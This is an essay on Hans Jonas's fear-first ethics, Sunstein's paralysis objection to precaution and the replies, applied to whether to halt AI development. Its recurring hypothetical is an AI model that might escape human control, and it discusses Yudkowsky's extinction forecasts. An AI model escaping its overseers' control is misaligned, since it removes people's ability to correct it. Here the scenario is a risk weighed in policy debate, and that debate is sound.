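# Does putting the worst forecast first block progress in AI? Objections to Hans Jonas's ethics and the replies

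## Jonas's rule and the objections to it

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish philosopher who studied under Martin Heidegger, left Germany in 1933 and taught for two decades at the New School for Social Research in New York. In his most widely read book, *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), he rethought ethics in light of nuclear war, ecological damage and genetic engineering. One of his rules was that if a technology could destroy humanity, a well-grounded forecast of disaster should outweigh an equally well-grounded hope. In this report, fear-first ethics means any ethics that gives forecasts of disaster this kind of priority in decisions about a technology.

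Jonas did not include AI in his list of dangers in 1979, but philosophers have since added it. His rule is harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons because many people expect AI to bring benefits comparable to a cure for cancer, which nobody expects of nuclear weapons. Critics therefore say that the rule, applied to AI, either forbids every course of action or gives up the cures and discoveries that AI would bring.

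### The imperative of responsibility

Jonas started from the claim that older ethical commands, such as loving one's neighbour, deal with people who share a present and with effects that follow soon after the act. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) pointed out that nobody used to blame a person for the distant, unintended effects of a well-considered act, because human power had a short reach. With modern technology, the effects spread across the planet and across generations. Many are irreversible, and they accumulate, so later people must act in new conditions for which experience is no guide. Knowledge of the consequences lags behind the technical knowledge that produces them. Jonas concluded that ignorance no longer excuses anyone, and that people who cannot foresee the results of their power have a reason to restrain it.

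From this Jonas drew a new command, the imperative of responsibility: "Act so that the effects of your action are compatible with the permanence of ..." The bluntest of his other wordings is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". In the most general, he asks people, in their present choices, to include "the future wholeness of Man" in what they will.

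The word "genuine" matters because Jonas wanted to protect what human beings are as well as the fact that they exist. He did not think that contented descendants would prove that all was well. If technology produced people who no longer minded losing their dignity, he wrote, "the absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation." *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes this passage.

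Jonas contrasted his rule with Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells each person to act only on a principle that could hold as a law for everyone. He thought Kant's test of consistency was too weak here, because there is no contradiction in the idea that humanity comes to an end, or that people living now secure their happiness in ways that keep later generations from existing. Jonas also addressed his rule to those who make public policy, rather than to individuals as Kant did, since private conduct does not operate on the scale at which humanity's survival is decided.

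Why humanity ought to continue at all is a harder question. Jonas answered it with a metaphysics in which nature has purposes and being is better than non-being. Bertrand Guillaume, a sympathetic reader, finds in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019) that Jonas never really established this answer. The debate about AI can leave the question open, because critics of Jonas's rule generally want humanity to survive too. They object to what he infers from that goal.

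### Fear as a way of finding out

The imperative does not define what makes a human life genuine. To discover this, Jonas used a method he called the heuristics of fear, which is to imagine in concrete detail what could be lost and notice what is horrifying about it. He thought people recognise evils much faster than goods. For example, hardly anyone who has never seen illness praises health. He concluded that moral philosophers should consult their fears before their wishes.

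Fearing distant technological dangers takes effort, and Jonas made two duties of it. People must first form an idea of the remote effects through careful thought experiments, like Aldous Huxley's in *Brave New World*. Then they must let the idea move them. Thomas Hobbes could build a political theory on the fear of violent death because everyone already has that fear. No one spontaneously fears for strangers who will live centuries from now, so people must deliberately make themselves ready to be affected by "the mere thought of possible fortunes and calamities of future generations".

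People can learn what they value from imagining a merely possible disaster as well as from imagining a probable one. Someone who recoils at the thought of a society in which machines make every political decision learns that she values self-government, but not how probable such a society is or whether to ban the machines. Jonas called the method a first word in the search for the good, probably not the last, and he granted that what people fear most need not be what most deserves fear. The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books still wondered whether anyone can safely take the norms for human well-being "simply from the extreme threats which we daily face".

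### The priority of the bad prognosis

Governments have to make decisions even though long-range forecasts are uncertain. Anyone who wants a near and certain benefit can pick the most favourable forecast, or declare that too little is known to justify giving anything up. Jonas therefore proposed a rule for deciding under uncertainty, the priority of the bad prognosis. In the German text, which Gabriel (2018) reprints for students in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*, Jonas writes that people must give the prophecy of doom *mehr Gehör*, more of a hearing, than the prophecy of salvation. The rule concerns how much weight to give each forecast in a decision. It doesn't require anyone to believe that disaster is the likelier outcome, so a minister could follow it while expecting things to go well.

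Jonas limited the rule in two ways. It applies only to matters of apocalyptic potential, where humanity itself is at stake, and the forecast must be serious and sufficiently well founded, which excludes merely pessimistic fantasies. When both conditions hold, the threat takes priority over the hope, even if the hope is just as well founded.

Commentators tend not to separate Jonas's method, the heuristics of fear, from his rule for deciding, which gives the prophecy of doom priority over hopes. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) describes Jonas as favouring the prophecy of doom by way of the heuristics of fear, and Bertrand Guillaume also treats the advice to heed warnings of catastrophe as part of that heuristics. The objections to fear-first ethics in AI are objections to the rule. A critic can accept that imagining disasters teaches people what they value and still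 deny that feared disasters should always outweigh hopes.

### Why humanity may never be the stake

Jonas begins his argument for the rule with the odds. He compares an untried experiment to a shot at a target, which can hit in only one way but miss in countless ways. People can accept many misses in small matters for the sake of an occasional hit, but none where a miss would threaten the foundations of the whole human enterprise. Evolution, he argues, works in tiny steps that never put everything at risk, so life survives its many mistakes. Modern technology compresses those steps into a few huge ones, and people take them faster than they can predict the results.

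The comparison with a target is loose, since how rare good outcomes are must depend on the technology, and many inventions have turned out tolerably well. But the argument does not need the comparison, because Jonas has a stronger point about correction. People who want to go ahead usually assume that they can fix problems as they appear. Jonas replies that some effects cannot be undone, and that technological developments gather momentum and go beyond what the people who began them planned. Each step narrows the next choice, and he says that we are free at the first step and slaves at all later ones. Caution is therefore needed at the beginning, even though the danger is hardest to see then.

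Under the heading "The Element of Wager in Human Action", Jonas then turns from the odds to what anyone has the right to bet. He argues that every action is partly a gamble, because nobody fully controls its outcome, and that it always puts other people's interests at risk too, because human affairs are so interconnected. Doing nothing is also a gamble, since he counts omission as an action. Strictly speaking, nobody may stake what belongs to someone else, but nobody could live by that rule. Jonas therefore permits such stakes as long as the agent does not recklessly risk something important for something trivial.

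Jonas allows a statesman to stake everything that other people have only to avoid a terrible future. A statesman may therefore lead his nation into a war that could destroy it if the alternative is terrible, but not for the sake of a magnificent future. Jonas reasons that one can live without the greatest good, but not with the greatest evil. Technological progress does not meet his condition because he thinks its promoters are improving on what people already have, not rescuing them from anything intolerable. A cancer patient might dispute that, and Jonas had a separate answer about medicine.

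A statesman may be excused for risking his nation's existence, but that excuse does not extend to risking humanity's. He knows that if his nation perishes, a human race and a living world will remain, and he can presume the consent of the people for whom he decides. Nobody can presume that future humanity consents to its own non-existence. Humanity has no right to suicide, even if an individual perhaps does. Jonas therefore lays down what the Claremont Review of Books calls his "stark imperative": "Never must the existence or essence of man as a whole be made a ..."

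Jonas treats the end of humanity as an infinite loss, which has no common scale with finite gains. He holds that no possible good outcome makes the risk of such a loss more acceptable. He says his rule reverses that of Descartes, who looked for certainty by treating whatever was doubtful as false. Under Jonas's rule, someone deciding about a doubtful but possible end of humanity should treat it as certain. A patient may reasonably choose a promising operation that could kill him, but on this view humanity has to make do with imperfect palliatives.

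Jonas's standard of evidence shifts, perhaps inconsistently, in a way that matters for AI. When he states the priority rule, he asks for a well-founded forecast, but by the end of the wager argument, a mere possibility is enough if the potential harm is large enough. Critics who object that the rule would ban almost anything, since somebody can always imagine how it might lead to extinction, are responding to the later passage. Defenders would do better to hold Jonas to his earlier requirement of a well-founded forecast.

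### How the rule differs from the precautionary principle

Regulators use a more familiar principle related to Jonas's rule, the precautionary principle, which is a family of rules about serious but unproven harms. The weak form allows regulators to act before they have proof. If a pesticide may be poisoning a river, for example, the lack of proof is no excuse for leaving it on sale. The strong form requires regulators to restrict the pesticide while the question is still open.

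Dinneen reports general agreement that Jonas laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, although Jonas never mentions it by name. Bertrand Guillaume sees a much larger difference between the principle and Jonas's ethics. A precautionary measure in law is provisional. Officials balance it against economic costs and expect to adjust it when the science improves. Jonas expected the uncertainty to be permanent, and he made the duty absolute. Guillaume finds the legal principle too weak for what is at stake, and Jonas's ethics hard to fit into democratic procedures.

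The weak principle only removes an excuse, and an official who follows it can still decide that the benefits outweigh the risks. Jonas's rule does not allow this, which brings it close to the strong principle. But his rule is narrower, since it applies to the pesticide only if humanity is in danger, and stricter, since no promised benefit can relax it. General arguments against precaution therefore do not automatically apply to Jonas, but where they do, he has less room to compromise than a regulator has.

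### From Jonas to a halt in AI development

*Entre a destruição e a redenção* (Henriques, 2025), an article in the Brazilian philosophy journal *Poiesis*, applies the rule directly to AI. It uses the rule to defend Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called for an indefinite, worldwide halt in *Time* magazine in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought six months was far too short. He expected that the first superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field), if built under anything like the conditions of the time, would kill everyone on Earth. He thought that making one safe could take thirty years or more, and that nobody would survive a failed first attempt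 to learn from it. He wanted governments to shut down the large computing clusters, cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, track the chips and, if necessary, bomb data centres that broke the ban.

Henriques says he lacks the technical competence to judge these forecasts. He mentions a survey published in 2022 in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power to AI, at 10 per cent, but his case does not rest on that number. He argues that there is a real possibility that AI will destroy humanity, and that on Jonas's terms the possibility alone is a reason to stop. He closes by comparing two mistakes. Carrying on when the critics of AI are right would kill you and your children and prevent later generations from being born, while halting when the believers in technology are right would only pause technical development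 and the competition of capital.

Much of this is faithful to Jonas. Extinction is a threat on the scale Jonas had in mind, and Yudkowsky's remark about the first attempt is the strongest form of Jonas's point about correction. Henriques also doesn't condemn all technology, and he insists that Jonas was no technophobe and wanted development at a responsible pace. But Henriques rests his argument on mere possibility, the more vulnerable of Jonas's two standards, when he could have argued that the forecast is well founded. A survey of opinion would be little more than a start on that argument.

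Henriques's comparison of mistakes is less faithful to Jonas, who said that his principle offers no calculation of advantages. Henriques has made such a calculation, so the size of the smaller loss matters, and "only a pause" is a very low estimate of it. He leaves out anything AI might have achieved in the meantime.

### Three objections to one decision

Suppose a company has trained an AI model that might speed up cancer research by years but might also escape human control, and its engineers cannot say how bad the consequences could be. On Henriques's reading, Jonas's rule requires the government to stop the project. People may object to that verdict for quite different reasons.

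One objection is that the rule leads to paralysis rather than a ban. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed this objection against precautionary rules in general. Banning the model's release could also end badly: patients could die for want of a treatment, or a less careful developer could build a more dangerous model first and lose control of it. If a bad forecast is enough to rule out an option, the government may neither allow the release nor ban it.

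Max More, the philosopher who proposed the proactionary principle, is concerned with who bears the burden of proof. Henriques wants development held back until there are enough data to set the bad forecasts aside, so the company would have to show that its model will not escape. That may be impossible for a system that nobody has yet used at scale. More would protect the freedom to innovate and make the government justify its ban. He could be right even if the rule gave perfectly clear instructions and the ban did very little harm.

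The remaining objection is about people who die waiting. Even if the rule is clear and developers ought to carry the burden of proof, a five-year halt means that some patients die who would have lived, if the model would in fact have led to better treatments. The rule gives their deaths no weight against a possible extinction. In a passage that Gabriel includes, Jonas warns that an ethics of preservation may demand greater sacrifices than all earlier commands to improve the human lot. Yet he also asked people to let the possible good fortune of later generations move them, along with the calamities. A critic can therefore use Jonas's own method against the rule, since a cured patient is at least as easy to imagine as an extinct species.

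These objections cannot all hold in full. If the rule forbids every option, it does not require a halt, and nobody dies waiting because of it. If it does require a halt, the paralysis objection fails. A defender can answer Sunstein by confining the rule to threats against humanity's existence, but the clearer the rule becomes, the more plainly it requires the government to stop the cancer model, and the more its defenders owe the patients an explanation.

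## Sunstein's argument that precaution forbids every option

A precautionary rule can keep the company from releasing its cancer model only if the rule favours stopping over releasing. Cass Sunstein denies that the strong precautionary principle does this. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (*University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, 2003), he argued that the principle, applied consistently, rules out regulation, inaction and everything in between. His book *Laws of Fear* (2005) develops the same criticism. He accepts the weak principle as a truism, though a useful one when an industry demands proof of harm before it will accept any regulation.

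### The argument in steps

Sunstein's case against the strong principle has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The strong precautionary principle forbids any step that may cause serious harm and that nobody has shown to be safe.
2. Every step open to a government, including regulation and doing nothing, may cause serious harm, and nobody has shown any of them to be safe.
3. The principle therefore forbids every step open to a government.

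Sunstein thinks nobody can follow the strong precautionary principle, because "it leads in no direction at all". This objection differs from the usual complaint that precaution is too expensive. A ban on every new technology might impoverish a country, but officials could follow it.

Sunstein's argument depends largely on how little evidence the principle requires. He sets aside fears with no scientific plausibility, since nobody thinks one worried person justifies a ban. Above that low threshold, even a speculative risk is enough to justify regulation, whatever the cost. But the possible harms of regulation need only meet the same threshold. Regulation can deprive people of something that would have saved their lives. It can push them towards a dangerous substitute, as a ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. It can also cost so much that people become poorer and their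 health suffers.

### Arsenic, modified food and the cancer model

In 2001 the US government was deciding whether to lower the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. By Sunstein's figures, the lower limit might save between five and 112 lives a year and would cost more than $200 million a year. A government that puts precaution first would seem bound to adopt the lower limit.

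However, some researchers think that spending on this scale causes deaths, because poorer people are less healthy. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), a shorter version of the argument for the magazine *Regulation*, Sunstein cites estimates that range from one death per $7 million of regulatory cost to one per $50 million. At those rates, spending $200 million a year would cause between four and 29 deaths a year. The stricter limit might therefore save more than a hundred people a year on balance, or it might kill more than it saves. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also pointed out that some local water companies had closed because they could not afford to remove the arsenic, and that their customers had dug private wells with even more arsenic in them.

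Sunstein does not endorse these estimates and says that other researchers dispute them. His argument depends only on reasonable people believing them, because the strong principle requires no better evidence.

Sunstein's example of genetically modified food concerns a lost benefit. Opponents fear that modified crops will damage ecosystems and human health, and since nobody knows these risks precisely, the strong principle seems to require strict controls. But modified crops may also be cheaper and healthier. Sunstein mentions golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A and which could do much good in poor countries. If strict controls stop farmers from growing such crops, people may die who would have lived. Sunstein admits that this view of the benefits is optimistic and open to dispute, but under the strong principle a plausible chance of many deaths is enough to count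 against the controls.

The cancer model fits the same pattern, since people could die whether it is released or banned. A ban may also make the country poorer than it would have been, with the health effects Sunstein describes. If the government compromised by limiting use to ten supervised laboratories, the model could still escape from one of them, and patients whose diseases those laboratories do not study would go on waiting. Nobody can show that any of these options is safe, so on Sunstein's reading the strong principle forbids them all.

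### Why people think precaution gives clear advice

If the principle forbids everything, its popularity needs explaining. Versions of it appear in at least fourteen international documents, and campaigners confidently use it against particular technologies. Sunstein argues that people can apply it only because they notice some risks and overlook others. Countries notice different risks. He cites Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers, who found Europe more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

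He also borrows an example from the political scientist Howard Margolis. In 1993 parents in New York City wanted asbestos removed from the schools, although a child was about three times as likely to be hit by lightning as to get cancer from the insulation. The parents turned against the removal work when it closed the schools for weeks. The asbestos was no safer than before, but they could now see the disruption that removing it caused.

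Sunstein traces this selective attention to five habits of mind. One is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. In experiments, people who had just received a coffee mug or a chocolate bar valued it much more than people who had not. When people think about risk, a new danger feels like a loss, but they hardly notice a benefit that never arrives. Another habit is believing that nature is benevolent, which many people do when they assume that natural things are safe and that danger comes from human interference. Sunstein cites an estimate that human sources caused only 25 of the 1,265 yearly cancer deaths from ionising radiation in England.

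The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People rush to buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, and fewer buy it as the memory fades.

Probability neglect goes further, because people who show it respond to how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid an experiment that might end in a $20 penalty. The median answer rose from $1 when the chance of the penalty was 1 per cent to $18 when it was 99 per cent. When the threat was a painful but harmless electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10 over the same range.

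The last habit is neglect of side effects, which Sunstein calls "system neglect". The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a computer-simulated region. They could drill wells, immunise children or improve the care of cattle, and the computer then projected the results over decades. Many participants, including highly educated ones, caused calamities, for example by adding cattle without expecting the herds to overgraze the land.

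Each of these habits could make someone too afraid of AI or too confident about it, as the invented cases in this table show.

| Habit of mind | Too much fear of AI | Too much confidence in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Patients reject a diagnostic system that misses a few tumours doctors now find, although it finds many more that doctors miss. | Office workers who rely on an AI assistant oppose its withdrawal after engineers discover a serious fault. |
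| Belief in a benevolent nature | A patient refuses any drug that an AI designed, but takes a herbal remedy that nobody has tested. | An official assumes that society will recover from any shock AI gives it, as a forest recovers from a fire. |
| Availability heuristic | A film about a machine uprising makes one seem likely. | Nobody can remember an AI that killed millions of people, so the idea seems absurd. |
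| Probability neglect | A voter wants the same ban whether the chance of extinction is one in ten or one in a billion. | A family longs for a cure and never asks how likely the model is to find one. |
| Neglect of side effects | A legislator bans the training of large models without asking whether developers will move abroad. | A company releases a model for drug research without asking what else people could make with it. |

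Sunstein also gives evidence that people tend to be unrealistically optimistic. People who live on flood plains are much less likely to insure themselves if there has been no recent flood. Lotteries succeed partly because buyers picture the prize and ignore the odds. Officials may overlook dangers beyond the short run, and treating a risk as negligible spares people anxiety. He grants that defenders of the precautionary principle can use this evidence to argue that the principle corrects an existing bias. He replies that people can neglect the interests that precaution might harm just as badly, including those of poor farmers and consumers who might gain from genetically modified crops.

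So we cannot use the psychology to determine whether the public fears AI too much or too little, or to show that a given precaution is a mistake. Sunstein thought the facts seemed to warrant strong measures against global warming, even though he suspected many of their supporters of neglecting probability.

Dörner's experiments give Jonas some support. The few participants who did well either foresaw the whole range of effects or took small, reversible steps. Jonas complained that modern technology advances in huge steps that people often cannot reverse.

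### Does every option carry a forbidden risk?

Sunstein's second premise holds in most real cases but is not logically necessary, because whether an option may cause serious harm depends on the facts and on how much evidence of harm the principle requires. He says at one point that, as a matter of logic, no society can be highly precautionary about all risks, but elsewhere he claims only that the problem arises in most real cases.

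Suppose the government makes the company spend a week on safety tests before it releases the cancer model. A patient could conceivably die because of the delay, so if any conceivable harm counts, the principle forbids the tests as well. If the principle requires good evidence of serious harm, the government can order the tests and might still have to forbid the release. A higher threshold, applied to both sides, would therefore make the principle usable in at least some cases. Sunstein accepts precautions of this kind when they impose little burden, and calls them prudent avoidance, but he regards them as sensible balancing, not as a defence of the strong principle.

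Sunstein answers other repairs similarly. He says that once defenders amend the principle so that it no longer forbids everything, it begins to look like an ordinary comparison of health risks, or of costs and benefits. That is true of some amendments, but a rule can compare risks and still give one kind a fixed priority over the others. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, does this. Sunstein's first complaint about maximin is that people who mean it should defend it under its own name. Jonas's rule, which covers only threats to humanity's existence, also ranks risks without becoming a cost-benefit calculation.

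### A burden of proof instead of a ban

Other critics have attacked the first premise, that the strong principle forbids whatever nobody has shown to be safe. Noah Sachs (2011), a professor of environmental law at the University of Richmond, gives the principle a different meaning in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. Sunstein was then running the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and Sachs feared that academic hostility to precaution would help defeat a reform of the law on toxic chemicals.

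Under his definition, the government should by default regulate any product or activity that poses a serious threat to health or the environment, even if scientists do not yet fully understand the threat. Whoever proposes the product or activity must show why the default should not apply. Defined this way, the principle forbids nothing outright, because a company can get the restriction lifted by producing the right evidence.

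Sachs points out that American law already works this way in places. The Food and Drug Administration keeps a new medicine off the market until the manufacturer has shown that it should be approved. The agency does approve medicines, though its delays may do harm. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when Sachs wrote, the EPA instead had to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. The Act required no routine risk assessment, and basic toxicity data did not exist for the vast majority of the chemicals in goods such as cookware and toys. Sachs thinks that shifting the burden to manufacturers would give them a reason to look for dangers before anyone gets hurt.

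Regulation also doesn't have to mean a ban. Sunstein himself cites four precautionary principles listed by the legal scholar Richard Stewart, and only the strictest calls for prohibition. Another would require anyone engaged in an uncertain activity to use the best available technology. Under such a rule, the company could release its cancer model if it used the best known methods of controlling it.

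Sachs's reading of the principle is stronger than Sunstein's. Sunstein's conclusion that the principle forbids every option follows only if a regulation is itself a risky step that must be proven safe, and the texts he quotes do not require that proof. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden on "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public". A government that blocks the cancer model is not the proponent of an activity in this sense, so it does not have to show that its ban is harmless.

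But this leaves open what the company has to prove, and Sunstein had already said that everything depends on that. If it must prove that the model cannot escape, it will probably fail, and the default becomes a ban in practice. Sachs also allows an easier test, which requires the company to show that the model's benefits outweigh its costs. The company might pass, but officials would then be weighing cures against catastrophes, which fear-first ethics is meant to prevent. Sachs can accept that because he concedes that the strong principle should not govern every risk, though a follower of Jonas cannot, at least where humanity is at stake.

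### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Sachs's definition also needs a moral defence. If the point of precaution is to save lives, a death for lack of a medicine matters as much as a death from a bad one, so it's not obvious why only the company should have to prove anything. One possible defence is that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one.

Several legal scholars make arguments that lead in this direction. *The Gun and the Paperweight*, a study of how people control risks, cites Gregory Keating for the view that cost-benefit analysis assumes a symmetry between harms and benefits that ordinary intuition and the law both reject. In *Regulating from Nowhere* (2010), Douglas Kysar argues that making environmental policy by risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis is critically flawed because it ranks outcomes from nobody's point of view, and so overlooks the difference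 between what a community does and what merely happens.

Sunstein could reply that the intuition is just loss aversion again. The case of the New York parents suggests a way to test this, by showing people both sides and seeing whether they still prefer the precaution. The parents did not. In other cases, though, people still distinguish between causing and allowing harm when they have full information. Most people think a surgeon must not kill a healthy man to save five patients with his organs, even when they know exactly how many would live, so their judgment is hard to attribute to inattention.

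The distinction helps the case for banning the cancer model only a little. If the model escapes and kills people, the company has caused their deaths, whereas a government that bans the model has not given anyone cancer. But the ban stops a willing company from helping willing patients, which is closer to holding back a lifeguard than to not attempting a rescue.

Keating's wider theory does not favour the ban either. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Keating (2018) gives special priority to the goods that people need for a decent and independent life, and he argues that physical safety, like health, is one of them. On that view, safety should come before the convenience of a better office assistant, but not necessarily before a treatment for cancer.

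Jonas can rely even less on the distinction between acts and omissions, because he counted omission as a kind of action. His defenders need another reason to rank extinction above the deaths of patients. They can find one in his argument that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, whether by acting or by failing to act.

### When fear is the right response

Sunstein's evidence raises a further problem for Jonas. If frightened people ignore probabilities, it seems perverse to ask them to be more frightened.

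Jonas's rule does not depend on anyone being afraid. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, stresses that Jonas based the imperative of responsibility on a theory about the value of being and used fear to supply a first motive for acting on it. A calm official could accept the priority of the bad prognosis because she accepts the argument about wagers. Evidence that fear distorts judgment therefore counts more against Jonas's method, the heuristics of fear, than against his rule.

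The method can also be defended if we are careful about what "ought to be afraid" means. In *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, Ferguson (2025) distinguishes several meanings. Fear is fitting when it matches its object. A child's fear of monsters under the bed is unfitting because there are none. Fear is expedient when it serves a person's goals. A diver in trouble may have good reason to be afraid, but panic won't help her reach the surface safely. Fear, or the lack of it, can also reveal a good or bad character.

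Whether fear is fitting depends on how strong it is, as well as on whether there is reason to be afraid at all. Someone who fears AI equally whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in a billion must have the wrong amount of fear in at least one case. The electric-shock experiment suggests that people often make this mistake, but it does not show that every fear of a terrible outcome is out of proportion.

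Jonas went further and made fear a duty, although nobody can feel afraid on command. Ferguson explains this duty using Aristotle, who described fear as a pain that comes from imagining a future evil and thought that people have some control over what they imagine. On this reading, Jonas requires people to imagine future evils, which they can do even if the feeling does not fully come. Aristotle observed that fear makes people deliberate, and that the rich and powerful tend to have too little of it. He advised lawgivers to make distant dangers seem close so that citizens would stay on guard.

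Aristotle and Sunstein seem to me to be describing the same mechanism. 

Vividly imagining a danger makes it feel near, and can also make people forget that it is improbable. Whether Jonas's exercise improves a person's judgment therefore depends on how seriously she already takes the danger. An executive who has never seriously considered losing control of her company's model may judge better after an hour spent imagining it. Someone who already lies awake worrying about it probably won't, and may judge worse. Aristotle recognized this risk when he compared people in the grip of emotion to dogs that bark at a knock before finding out whether the visitor is a friend. The exercise suits people who underrate a danger, but whether people underrate the dangers of AI is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

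Franzini Tibaldeo explains that Jonas wanted fear to balance hope and give people the courage to take responsibility, not to stop them from acting. Jonas accepted that hope and daring should lead at some times, though he thought his own time was not one of them. A critic could argue that the age of AI is such a time. Ferguson is more worried that fear can turn into despair, exhaustion or stubborn denial. He finds little in Jonas about how to prevent this, or about whether children should be asked to fear as much as adults.

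Franzini Tibaldeo and Ferguson disagree about Jonas's politics. Jonas wrote that a well-informed tyranny might cope with ecological disaster better than a liberal democracy. Franzini Tibaldeo reads this as a provocation meant to show people what they must avoid. Ferguson quotes Jonas's memoirs, where he repeated that democracy and individualism may not be the best forms of government and life for the challenges ahead. That makes Franzini Tibaldeo's milder reading hard to accept in full. His remedy is better than Jonas's, though. He wants people to discuss their fears in public, partly because governments can exploit fears that people keep to themselves. Public discussion would also help with the problem Sunstein identified, because the patients and the engineers could each point out risks that the other had overlooked.

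## Limiting the rule to threats against humanity's existence

Sunstein's objection holds against a principle that any serious risk can trigger. Jonas's defenders reply that his rule gives priority to the bad prognosis only when there is a well-grounded forecast of a threat to humanity as a whole, so it cannot paralyse officials in the great majority of their decisions. Arsenic in American drinking water, for example, may have killed people, and so may the cost of removing it, but neither could have ended the human race. A government can make decisions like this one by counting lives, comparing costs with benefits or following Sachs's default.

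Even critics of Jonas read his rule this narrowly. In *Hans Jonas*, a collection edited by Nielsen-Sikora and Gordon (2017), the philosopher Eva Buddeberg complains that the imperative of responsibility covers only the survival of humanity and the planet, and is no general guide to acting responsibly. She is right that nobody could live by it alone, but its narrowness helps answer Sunstein. The rule doesn't apply to a hospital's choice of diagnostic system, so the hospital has to look elsewhere for guidance. The company's cancer model falls under the rule only if its escape could endanger humanity, not just the city around the laboratory.

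### Forecasts and fearful fantasies

Jonas also restricted which forecasts count. He gave priority to "well-grounded possibilities of disaster (different from mere fearful fantasies)", and *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) takes this passage as the core of the rule. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas wanted people to develop new forecasting techniques and use them to make the practical consequences of an invention vivid. Buddeberg adds that he later called for a new science, "futurology", to show the remote effects of technology. So people are supposed to imagine outcomes that someone has projected with care. A film about a robot uprising is a fantasy in this sense, but a forecast could qualify if it sets out the steps by which people might lose control of an AI system and gives evidence for each step.

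Nobody has settled how probable a threat must be before the rule applies. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* suggests a threshold of plausibility, which AI might pass even if the fear that a particle collider will create a black hole that swallows the Earth might not. *AI Risk Is Not a Pascal's Wager* describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade. They gave answers like 10, 20 or 50 per cent, sometimes 99 per cent, and never one in a sextillion. These people probably worry about AI more than most, so their answers do not show that the forecast is well grounded. But anyone who finds even the lowest of these figures roughly credible is dealing with the kind of probability people reason about every day.

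### An enormous loss that is still finite

Narrowing the rule does not completely remove the paralysis. In some decisions, every option could end humanity, and if that is an infinite loss, as Jonas held, every option looks infinitely bad. In a draft for a Cambridge workshop on climate ethics, Matthew Rendall tries to save the rule by denying that the loss is infinite.

Rendall starts from a dispute between two economists. In 2009 Martin Weitzman reviewed 22 studies of climate change and warned of a small but significant chance that the world would warm by ten or even twenty degrees. He argued that a disaster on that scale could dominate a cost-benefit analysis even if improbable. William Nordhaus replied that anyone who accepted this reasoning would "drown in a sea of anxiety", because there are countless infinitely bad outcomes to worry about.

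Infinite values cause the same trouble in Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century philosopher, argued that people should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so Pascal did not need God's existence to be likely. But the philosopher Alan Hájek points out that going for a hamburger instead also has infinite expected value, because somebody who does so might still end up believing in God.

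Treating the losses as infinite doesn't solve the problem. High emissions might cause runaway warming. Cutting emissions might conceivably cause a worldwide depression, the rise of militarist governments and nuclear war, in an example Rendall takes from the philosopher Neil Manson. If both disasters are infinitely bad, both policies have an infinitely negative expected value, even though one is much more likely to end badly. Sunstein's objection therefore succeeds against Jonas's version of the rule, at least where every option carries some risk to humanity.

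Rendall answers that the end of humanity would be a loss far greater than any disaster in recorded history, but a finite one. Suppose the loss is *L*, and its probability is *p* if a government acts and *q* if it does not. The expected losses are then *pL* and *qL*. If *p* is greater than *q*, acting is worse, however large *L* is. The government can therefore compare its options again, and because *L* is so large, even a small difference between *p* and *q* matters a great deal.

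Jonas would probably have resisted this repair, because it puts the end of humanity and ordinary gains on one scale. A defender who wants to stay closer to Jonas could rank options by how likely they are to end humanity, and consider cures and costs only when those likelihoods are equal. This ranking also avoids the trouble with infinity. However, a government that followed it would have to give up any number of cures to reduce the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion.

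### Insuring against the theory that is probably wrong

Giving the bad forecast priority can sound biased towards pessimists. Rendall replies that what people have most reason to do can differ from what they have most reason to believe. For example, few people who buy fire insurance believe their house will burn down next year.

He develops the point with an example from Weitzman. A homeowner can insure her house against fire for $200 a year, and the policy would be worth $500,000 to her if it burned down. One adviser tells her that the chance of a fire is 1 in 10,000 a year, and another says 1 in 1,000. She thinks the first adviser is more likely to be right and gives him 60 per cent of her trust, which leaves 40 per cent for the second. The expected payout is:

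- from the optimist's estimate, 0.6 × 1/10,000 × $500,000 = $30
- from the pessimist's estimate, 0.4 × 1/1,000 × $500,000 = $200

The total is $230, which is more than the premium. She should therefore buy the insurance even though she thinks the optimist is probably right, in which case the policy is worth only $50 a year to her.

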